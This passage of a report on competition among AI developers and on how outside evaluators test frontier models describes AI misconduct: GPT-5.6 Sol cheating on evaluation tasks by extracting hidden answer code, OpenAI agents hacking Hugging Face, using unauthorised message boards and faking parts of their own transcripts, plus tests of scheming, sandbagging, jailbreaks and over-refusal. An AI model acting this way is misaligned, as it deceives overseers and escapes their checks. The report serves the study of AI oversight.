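Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, fared worse. It shows how repeated hiring by larger rivals can hurt a young company, though it is not primarily a safety lab. One co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, left for Meta in late 2025. In January 2026 two more, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went back to OpenAI with another researcher, and other employees were reportedly considering following them. Thinking Machines had been trying to raise $4 billion to $5 billion at a valuation of up to $50 billion. Renbarger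 and Weber expected the departures to worry investors, who in such a young company are paying largely for the people.

Computing costs make it easier for large developers to hire researchers away from new labs. A lab that spends most of its money on computing has less left for salaries, and its shares may be worth nothing if the next funding round fails. A large developer can offer cash, shares that are easier to sell, and more computing power, which alone might persuade a researcher who cares about safety.

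### Buying the company

Goodfire, a newcomer, works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, and sells tools based on that research. Investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026).

That summer, OpenAI was trying to understand why its models had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Its leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times, as The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November. A senior OpenAI manager suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or finding some other way to do business with it, according to IT之家's Chinese summary of that report, *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. That price would have been over four times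 Goodfire's February valuation.

Goodfire's managers believed the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. Mowshowitz took this as a clue to their motives, and the reported reason is indeed commercial, but staying independent also keeps Goodfire's tools available to OpenAI's competitors. In November, Goodfire agreed to do evaluation work for OpenAI instead. Anthropic had already made its first direct investment in another start-up in 2025, when it bought a small share of Goodfire for $1 million.

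Economists have studied what can go wrong when an incumbent does manage to buy a newcomer. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, argue that some drug companies buy a competitor's project in order to shut it down. The reason is that a new drug is worth less to a company that already sells a similar one, because many of its sales would come at the expense of the old drug. The buyer shuts the project down, although the newcomer would have finished it, when

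$$\pi_{\text{both}} - \pi_{\text{old}} < k < \pi_{\text{new}}.$$

Here $k$ is the cost of finishing the drug, and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is what the newcomer would earn from it while competing with the incumbent. The incumbent earns $\pi_{\text{old}}$ from its old drug alone and would earn $\pi_{\text{both}}$ if it owned both drugs.

Suppose an incumbent's drug earns 100 and a newcomer has a rival drug that costs 20 to finish. Both drugs would earn 110 in total under one owner, or 40 each if the companies competed. The newcomer would finish its drug to earn 40, but the incumbent would not finish it for an extra 10. The incumbent would, however, pay up to 60 to avoid competition, the difference between 100 and 40. The newcomer should accept anything above the 20 it expects to make on its own. Both companies gain from the sale, but patients never get the second drug because the incumbent doesn't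 finish it.

To see whether this happens, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma followed more than 16,000 drug projects. Projects acquired by a company with an overlapping product, meaning one that treated the same kind of condition in the same way, were nearly a quarter less likely to continue than those acquired by other companies. The difference was larger when the buyer faced little competition or had a patent with many years left, as the theory predicts. They estimate that between 5.3 and 7.4 per cent of the acquisitions in the sample were killer acquisitions, which were especially common just below the size at which companies must report a deal to American antitrust authorities.

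OpenAI was apparently interested in Goodfire because it wanted to use the technology, not because it wanted to shut down a competitor. OpenAI has its own interpretability researchers, but its business doesn't depend on selling interpretability tools, so Goodfire didn't threaten an existing product. A $5 billion purchase would also have been far too big to escape notice. A more realistic worry is that OpenAI could have stopped selling the tools to other developers. This would have raised rivals' costs, probably including Anthropic's.

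Meta's attempt to buy Safe Superintelligence is a closer match, since both companies want to build AI that surpasses people. But Safe Superintelligence had no product on the market, and Meta was hiring researchers at great expense that summer, so Meta probably wanted to put the team to work. Neither purchase went ahead, so nobody can check what either buyer would have done with the company.

The drug study's measure may also miss the kind of damage that matters here. It counts a project as surviving if development continues. If Meta had bought Safe Superintelligence, it could have kept every researcher and experiment and dropped only the promise to protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. The project would have counted as surviving, even though the lab had lost its reason for existing.

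### Cutting off its access to models

Large developers can also refuse to sell access to their models. The best-known cases involve the coding tools Windsurf and Cursor, not safety labs. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models with less than a week's notice. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for the company to be selling Claude to OpenAI.

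OpenAI did much the same to Cursor in August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor's maker for $60 billion. It invoked a change-of-ownership clause and set a cut-off date of 12 November. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI-Cursor breakup*, OpenAI said that Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before and that it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service. Cursor's co-founder replied that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 per cent of the tool's traffic, and Anthropic quickly offered more capacity for Claude.

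OpenAI extended the cut-off deadline and then, in December, agreed to keep supplying the tool, by then called Grok Build, and to include its most capable models. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the new contract has stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. The threat may therefore have improved OpenAI's terms, though it probably couldn't have harmed Cursor much.

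Losing access to a developer's models is a much more serious threat to an outside evaluator than to a coding tool or a lab that trains its own models. The evaluator has no substitute for the models it tests, while a coding tool can switch to another good model and the lab may not need a competitor's at all.

### Testing each other's models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other access to their models to look for faults. Each company ran its own safety tests in June and early July, and they published their reports on the same day in August.

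Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, which were already on sale, through the interface that outside developers use, and each switched off some of its safety filters for the other. Anthropic examined four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and compared them with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It could not use tests that required access to a model's private reasoning, and its tools did not work well with o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model. The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings.

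In the largest part of Anthropic's work, a version of Claude played users and invented situations designed to tempt the model being tested into misbehaving. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) pooled about 1,000 of these conversations, each 32 turns long, along with 250 longer ones. Another copy of Claude then scored the results, usually without being told which model it was judging. Withholding the model's identity reduces the risk of favouritism, but a Claude model might still prefer answers that resemble its own.

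Bowman and colleagues found o3 at least as well behaved as Anthropic's Claude models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, and often gave detailed help with requests about drugs, bombs or terrorist attacks, sometimes without any pretext from the user. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were the most likely to end up encouraging simulated users who seemed delusional. However, o3 refused harmless requests in about 4 per cent of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

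OpenAI (2025) reported that the Claude models followed their developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, and did slightly better than o3 on one such test. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. On difficult factual questions they refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more things up. In tests for scheming, where a model secretly works against its instructions, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best.

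Both companies warned against using the figures to rank the models, because each knew its own models better and had built its tests around them. The exercise was more useful for finding gaps in each company's testing. OpenAI had not prioritized some of the situations Anthropic tried, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing to the press. But neither company had to delay a launch. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by the time the reports appeared, and could say it had since improved on several of the faults.

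By the four questions at the start of the report, each company accommodated the other. Each chose its own tests and staff and published its own findings about the other. The exchange was easier to agree on than most requests from a newcomer because both companies had something to offer and something to lose. A small lab cannot offer OpenAI the chance to examine a model as important as Claude.

Soon after Anthropic and OpenAI ran joint safety tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude and accused OpenAI of breaking the terms of service, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*. Researchers at both companies still wanted to repeat the tests, and Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini hoped they would become regular practice.

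OpenAI and Anthropic have apparently not repeated their testing of each other's models. In 2026 they discussed a legally binding agreement that would again have covered only models on sale, with a promise not to keep each other's data. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the talks in September as still under way. The Information's original report, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, places them before that year's security incidents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), relying on a podcast's summary, said the companies had abandoned the deal at the contract stage for unknown reasons. If so, they balked at a more formal version of something they had already done once. OpenAI was nevertheless still telling reporters in mid-September that it was working with Anthropic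 and Google DeepMind on safety (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

Ehsan suggests some possible obstacles. A competitor that tests a model learns where it breaks, and could use its answers to train a cheaper imitation. Deleting the data afterwards would help prevent imitation, but the testers would still remember what they had seen. A written warning from a competitor could also be used in court against a company that ignored it. Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous". He meant that companies would therefore take the warnings seriously, but the same liability gives their lawyers a reason to oppose written warnings.

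A law requiring every developer to take part in testing would remove the advantage of staying out. As Ehsan points out, it would also add to the fixed cost of releasing a leading model, which would burden small companies most. If the incumbents tested only each other, a new safety-focused laboratory might have to pay for tests designed by its largest competitors.

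## Copying rivals' safety commitments, and dropping them

Large developers can also respond to a safety-focused rival by adopting its practices. Anthropic's founders counted on this when they started the company, and it is a large part of their case for building a technology they consider dangerous. Dario Amodei calls the idea a "race to the top".

### How a race to the top should work

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the aim as getting AI companies to compete on safety. One company adopts a costly practice. Researchers, customers or officials reward the company, and rivals copy the practice to avoid losing out.

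His best evidence comes from recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls asking new employees who had joined because of a particular practice to say so to the companies they had turned down. After a few did, he writes, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice.

Amodei has an obvious interest in this story, and his recruits may not be reliable witnesses. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to name whatever practice the company is proud of. Other companies may then overestimate how much recruits care about such practices.

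A company has reason to copy a rival's safety practice, and to keep it, only while going without the practice would cost more than the practice itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a practice costs each company 10 a year, and that a company without it loses recruits worth 15 to rivals that have it. A company without the practice will therefore copy it. Once every company has it, none gains recruits, but each keeps it because dropping it would still cost 15. If recruits lose interest and that loss falls to 8, every company will want to drop the practice.

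Recruits must also be able to tell a real safety commitment from an impressive document. If nobody can, a company will publish the document instead, because that takes less than keeping a real commitment.

A promise to stop training is harder to sustain than most safety practices, because how much a company loses by pausing depends on what its rivals do. For example, it may lose only 10 if everyone stops, but 40 if its rivals carry on and it falls behind, which is far more than the recruits are worth. So the mechanism may fail for pauses even if it works well for testing models or publishing risk reports.

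Amodei also acknowledges that a company can do more to raise its rivals' standards if it leads the field, but that leading speeds the field up. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy on balance. Mowshowitz disagrees. He considers even Anthropic's standards far too low, so he doesn't think a race towards them makes up for a faster race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can still influence its rivals from second place.

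### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are the best test of the argument, because all five incumbents eventually published one. The main steps took only eight months.

| Date | Document | What happens if safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic pauses training of more capable models |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (a trial version) | OpenAI does not release a model that still poses more than "medium" risk, or develop one further if it still poses "critical" risk |
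| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Google puts release or development on hold, or adds other precautions |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed by 16 companies at a summit in Seoul | In extreme cases, the company does not develop or release the model at all |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted the basic design of Anthropic's policy. Each named dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and promised to test for them and to strengthen its safeguards as models approached them. Each also included some rule about stopping, though Google's rule allowed an alternative to stopping. Google's first version was also more tentative in other ways, such as not settling which safeguards applied at each level of capability.

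The companies copied only some of one another's commitments. OpenAI's framework covered the risk of dangerously persuasive models, but Anthropic's and Google's did not. OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, and Google added a similar one, for harmful manipulation, in September. Anthropic required its board to approve changes to its policy after consulting the company's trust. OpenAI and Google could not copy this arrangement because they had no equivalent body. The Seoul commitments let each company set its own thresholds and provided no penalty for breaking them.

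The order of events fits Amodei's account, but governments were also pressing developers to publish safety policies. Britain asked leading developers to do so before its AI summit in November 2023, and the Seoul signatories promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR, then part of another nonprofit, had also helped to develop the idea, so it did not come from Anthropic alone.

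Meta and xAI are the most telling cases. Both went without a safety framework for more than a year after Anthropic published its own, with no obvious harm to their business, and both published one in the month of the Paris deadline. Concern for their reputation among safety-minded recruits had apparently not been enough to make them do so earlier. xAI published only a draft, which it promised to complete within three months but did not finish until August. Anthropic's example may have given officials a model to ask for, but the officials seem to have done more to persuade the two companies.

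### How the promises weakened

Anthropic was also early to write an exception for competition into its policy. In October 2024 it added a note that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, reasoning that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge how serious the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

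In February 2025 Google DeepMind revised its framework to present its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which would protect society only if other developers took similar precautions. In April OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, to avoid a race to the bottom.

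In the same revision, OpenAI also narrowed its promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models, meaning versions trained further for a particular purpose. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to the change and complained that OpenAI had made it quietly.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally. It would now stop for lack of adequate safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish safety plans and regular reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told *Time* magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on.

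Kaplan's argument has some force, since a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, the least careful sets the standard for the rest. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the new policy, told *Time* he also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger might grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

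Later in 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, written by an engineer, dismissed this as a promise the company would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

These retreats don't prove that one company copied another. All three faced the same competition, and political pressure also eased in January 2025, when President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. Based on Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's theory, one would expect companies to drop non-binding promises when political pressure eases, although Anthropic wrote its exception before the election. The companies still published frameworks and tested models while they loosened the promises whose burden depends most on what their rivals do.

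Anthropic has nevertheless accepted some delays without knowing whether others would match them. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company had held back its model Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. In February, the company also removed its obligation to pause even if others did not. It can still choose to delay, but outsiders can no longer hold it to a rule.

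### Scoring the promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani examined eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from developers, beginning in July 2023. They turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on their public disclosures.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, while the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it. The average there was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct, because a company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would also get zero. They are also out of date, because they describe the companies before the models, security breaches and policy changes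 of 2026.

In a later assessment, published in December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, had a panel of experts grade eight developers on their safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+. The panel judged the quality of the practices as well as whether companies had kept their word, so the grades do not show whether compliance with the 2023 commitments had improved. They also predate Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge.

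### Two essays on slowing down

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published the second part of his essay on pacing AI development. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published theirs a few hours later, as Landymore (2026) noted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities) by at least six weeks. He said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and was not reacting to an incident. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026: *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay,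 calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

His larger proposal is a law with five parts:

- Developers would assess the risks of a new model before they train it or use it internally, and report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test leading models.
- Every leading developer would admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI had already pledged to do in September.
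- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- The government could block the training or release of models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

A qualified agency would set those levels and could lengthen the waiting period, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The law would apply only to the leading companies, which counts against the suspicion that Anthropic mainly wants to burden small rivals. Anthropic might still gain if the rules burden its largest competitors more. Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

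Altman and Brockman were much less specific. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers could relax the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" in a message quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

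OpenAI did suggest a way to measure capability. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts a text, and a lower score is better:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of pieces in the text, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations.

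A perplexity score depends on the text and on how a model divides it into pieces, so two laboratories' scores may not be comparable. According to the Turkish technology site Webtekno, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that comparison is difficult and that perplexity misses what a model gains by reasoning in writing before it answers. OpenAI calculated its published scores on its own internal code, which outsiders cannot use to check them.

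Pachocki had proposed the measure the week before OpenAI's post, so the post was not simply a reaction to the essay Amodei published the same day. That makes the timing weaker evidence of a race to the top, in which one company announces restraint and its main rival follows. The two companies' evidence of restraint also differs. Altman and Brockman pointed to OpenAI's pause in training and testing in September, which came after a series of security breaches.

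Outsiders cannot easily confirm Anthropic's delay either. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough to proceed. Anthropic had already listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its October registration statement. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so Tech Trenches believes the delay is real, but not that it is new. Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research in the meantime, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

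The voluntary steps may not slow progress by much. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated their effects with a forecasting model built by his organisation, the AI Futures Project. In the model, the six-week delay put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate he considers slightly too low. A 14-day wait after every new AI model put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days put it off by about two months.

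Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model but looked further ahead, to the arrival of superintelligence. They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. In September Amodei had hoped that pacing might give an extra year or two. The two studies' estimates broadly agree, but this is weak confirmation because both rest on the same very uncertain model.

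Amodei now writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He still believes in the race to the top, but he wants a law for companies that refuse to join it. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that lawmakers could stop a determined company from complying only on paper. He mentions Meta and xAI as companies that might try this, and notes that Anthropic already has one framework to satisfy California's law and another that it treats as its real policy.

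## How outside evaluators get access, time and permission to publish

No general law of the kind Amodei proposes governs outside testing yet, so developers make most of the decisions about it. An evaluation normally starts when a developer invites an evaluator. They agree on the questions, sign a confidentiality agreement, and settle what the evaluator may see and for how long. The developer then reviews the draft and removes what it considers secret before the evaluator publishes. The developer can weaken the result at any of these steps, for example by narrowing the questions or shortening the test, even if everything in the published report is true.

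### Invitation and scope

METR tested the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without their developers' involvement, but it lists its evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships with the companies. Companies choose who can test anything unreleased or internal. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced that METR would assess the models' behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A company could get an accurate and reassuring report by inviting only specialists in a risk that its model doesn't pose.

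The company also has a large say in what kind of review takes place. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds, in which outsiders run their own tests, check OpenAI's methods, or try the model on tasks from their own profession. Before releasing gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained the model to be as dangerous as possible to see what a malicious user might achieve. It asked outsiders to review these experiments rather than repeat them, because few of them had the necessary computers and expertise. OpenAI adopted some of the reviewers' advice and published its reasons for rejecting the rest. This is a respectable arrangement, but a reviewer who cannot run the experiment is less likely to find something the company missed.

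### The confidentiality agreement

Evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement before they see anything private. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, "confidential information" covers the company's technology and business, the output of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement. Evaluators need OpenAI's written approval to publish any of it. In one excerpt, the restrictions lapse after two years, except those on trade secrets.

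The same excerpt lets researchers publish what they learn from a model version on general sale. But some of the most informative tests use versions that never go on sale, such as one without safety training, so those results can stay confidential after the launch.

OpenAI reviews drafts for factual accuracy as well as for secrets. This can catch mistakes, but it also gives the company a say in interpretation, such as whether a model "concealed" something or merely failed to mention it. Even a review confined to secrets can affect the conclusions. A person familiar with the laboratories' past dealings told Reuters that what the labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

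### What each level of access can show

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access by how much of the model's internals the evaluator can see.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What evidence this can yield |
|---|---|---|
| Released product only | Use the model as a customer would | Faults that get past the safeguards, but only once the public has the model |
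| Black-box | Question the model before release, sometimes with its written reasoning visible or without its safety training | Dangerous abilities and tendencies that the evaluator's prompts happen to bring out |
| Grey-box | Also see the probability of each word and some internal signals, and train the model further on chosen data | More precise estimates, and a better idea of the worst the model could do |
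| White-box | Also inspect and alter the model's internal workings in full | Hidden behaviour that questioning can miss entirely |

Evaluators also need information about the model. If they know how the company ran its own tests, they can tell whether a poor score reflects a real limit of the model or a weak test. A company may offer as little as a yes-or-no assurance, as OpenAI once did when it told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

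Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Outsiders can use a model's word probabilities to work out its size and design, and a leaked account of how an evaluator got past the safeguards would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers or having evaluators work on site.

More access does not always produce a better audit. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied the level of access, the number of queries and the size of the probe, and recorded the best score any of their designs achieved with each combination. When two combinations give the same score, an auditor can substitute one resource for another, such as using more queries to make up for less access.

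They tested this on three tasks. The first was to measure how differently a model treats two groups of people, and there queries and computing power mattered more than access. In the second, a developer sometimes replaced the model's real response with its response to a different input. Access was decisive in that task, and access to the layers closest to the input helped most. The third was to detect lies by four large language models. The probe needed access to one internal layer, but further layers added little. When the probe's training had not included that kind of lie, extra access did not always help, but using a larger probe did.

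A company that won't open up its model could offer more queries for a fairness audit, but this would be a poor substitute when the auditor suspects the company of doctoring the answers. However, the first two of the three tasks used small artificial classifiers, and none measured dangerous abilities such as hacking. A better probe might also need less access than the ones used in these tasks.

### How much time

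Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run the tests they already have but cannot design new ones or repeat those that failed.

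Some simple arithmetic, with invented numbers, shows why repetition matters. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000. The chance that an evaluator sees it at least once in $n$ runs is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n,$$

which is about 39 per cent for 500 runs and 95 per cent for 3,000. An evaluator who has time for only 500 runs will probably report, truthfully, that it found nothing. Grey-box access can make up for some of the lost time, because an evaluator who sees the probabilities can estimate how likely a rare answer is without waiting for it to appear.

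Longer tests can delay a launch and take up staff time at the company. The model may also change during the 20 days, so the evaluator could be testing a noticeably different version from the one the company releases.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR complained in April 2025 that it had limited time with OpenAI's o3. Its access then improved with each major evaluation. For the GPT-5 evaluation that August, OpenAI answered a new "assurance checklist", and METR had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning for signs that GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

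In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final GPT-5.6 Sol model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning. It also provided a guide to setting up its coding software, updated answers to a questionnaire, scores on other tests and reports of incidents inside the company. METR's summary shows that access had improved, but it does not state how many days METR had, so it is unclear whether METR now had enough time.

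Even so, the main test failed to produce a usable number. It estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, above 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, if it excluded those attempts. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

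METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on the scores OpenAI had shared. It was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving, which suggested that the monitoring would catch worse behaviour too. But a later model might have learned to hide its misbehaviour better, and METR wrote that a traditional pre-release test could not rule this out, because doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

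OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post. METR disclosed this at the top and explained in a footnote that there was an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential material. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

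This right mattered more because METR's access had improved. METR's own test was inconclusive, so it relied on private material from OpenAI, and the more it used that material, the more of its argument OpenAI could have blocked. An evaluator with less access to a model has weaker evidence but may be freer to publish it.

### The Frontier Risk Report

A month earlier, METR had published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on better terms. The report examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their reasoning, and private information on how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, which decided what non-public information METR could disclose. The companies had no right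 to approve the public report, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response.

The companies could also influence the report by redacting or disguising any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions, and some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

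Any company could also leave quietly before it approved the release of its information. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to leave, so the four that stayed may look better than the industry as a whole. xAI is not among the four, and readers cannot tell whether it declined, left partway through or was never invited.

METR acknowledged that its dependence on good relations with the companies affected both the offer of a silent exit and how hard it fought redactions. It also said that it avoided obvious comparisons between companies and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

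### Two days at OpenAI become six

On 29 July 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about the Hugging Face break-in. Six resembled questions METR had published the day before, such as how the agents had reasoned and whether they had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour. The question was fair, though a "yes" would shift some of the blame from the models to the test.

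The agreement left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. OpenAI also set the period to be covered, from 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could therefore answer all seven questions correctly and still not explain how OpenAI came to have such a model. They also could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

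METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) includes an unusually detailed timeline. The three investigators began their planned two days with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. They asked for more and received about 200. The full copy of the agents' message board arrived late on the last day. Their first draft warned that they could not draw confident conclusions. They then proposed a broader set of data, but offered to proceed without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to proceed without the broader set because assembling it would have taken much longer.

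During a second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators measured the gap. They took random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated the coverage at roughly 30 per cent, and invited the investigators back on 15 and 16 August to search a much more complete set of transcripts. This time they traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that had produced them.

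The third visit also changed the findings, because METR and Redwood learned only then that some agents had successfully faked parts of their own transcripts. If they had published after the second visit, they could have described the gaps honestly and still missed the tampering. OpenAI deserves some credit for confirming the problem and supplying the data, but it was free to stop after two days.

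OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The private version of the report had more than a hundred verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone over several rounds of comments. They said that, apart from what they had marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

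In a footnote, the outside evaluators admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future accidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report, but they stood by their findings. The admission makes them more credible than if they had kept quiet, but readers cannot compare the drafts to see what changed. OpenAI commented on METR's drafts, but METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Both reports came out on the same day, with OpenAI's running to 37 pages and the outside evaluators' to 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

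### Testing without a contract

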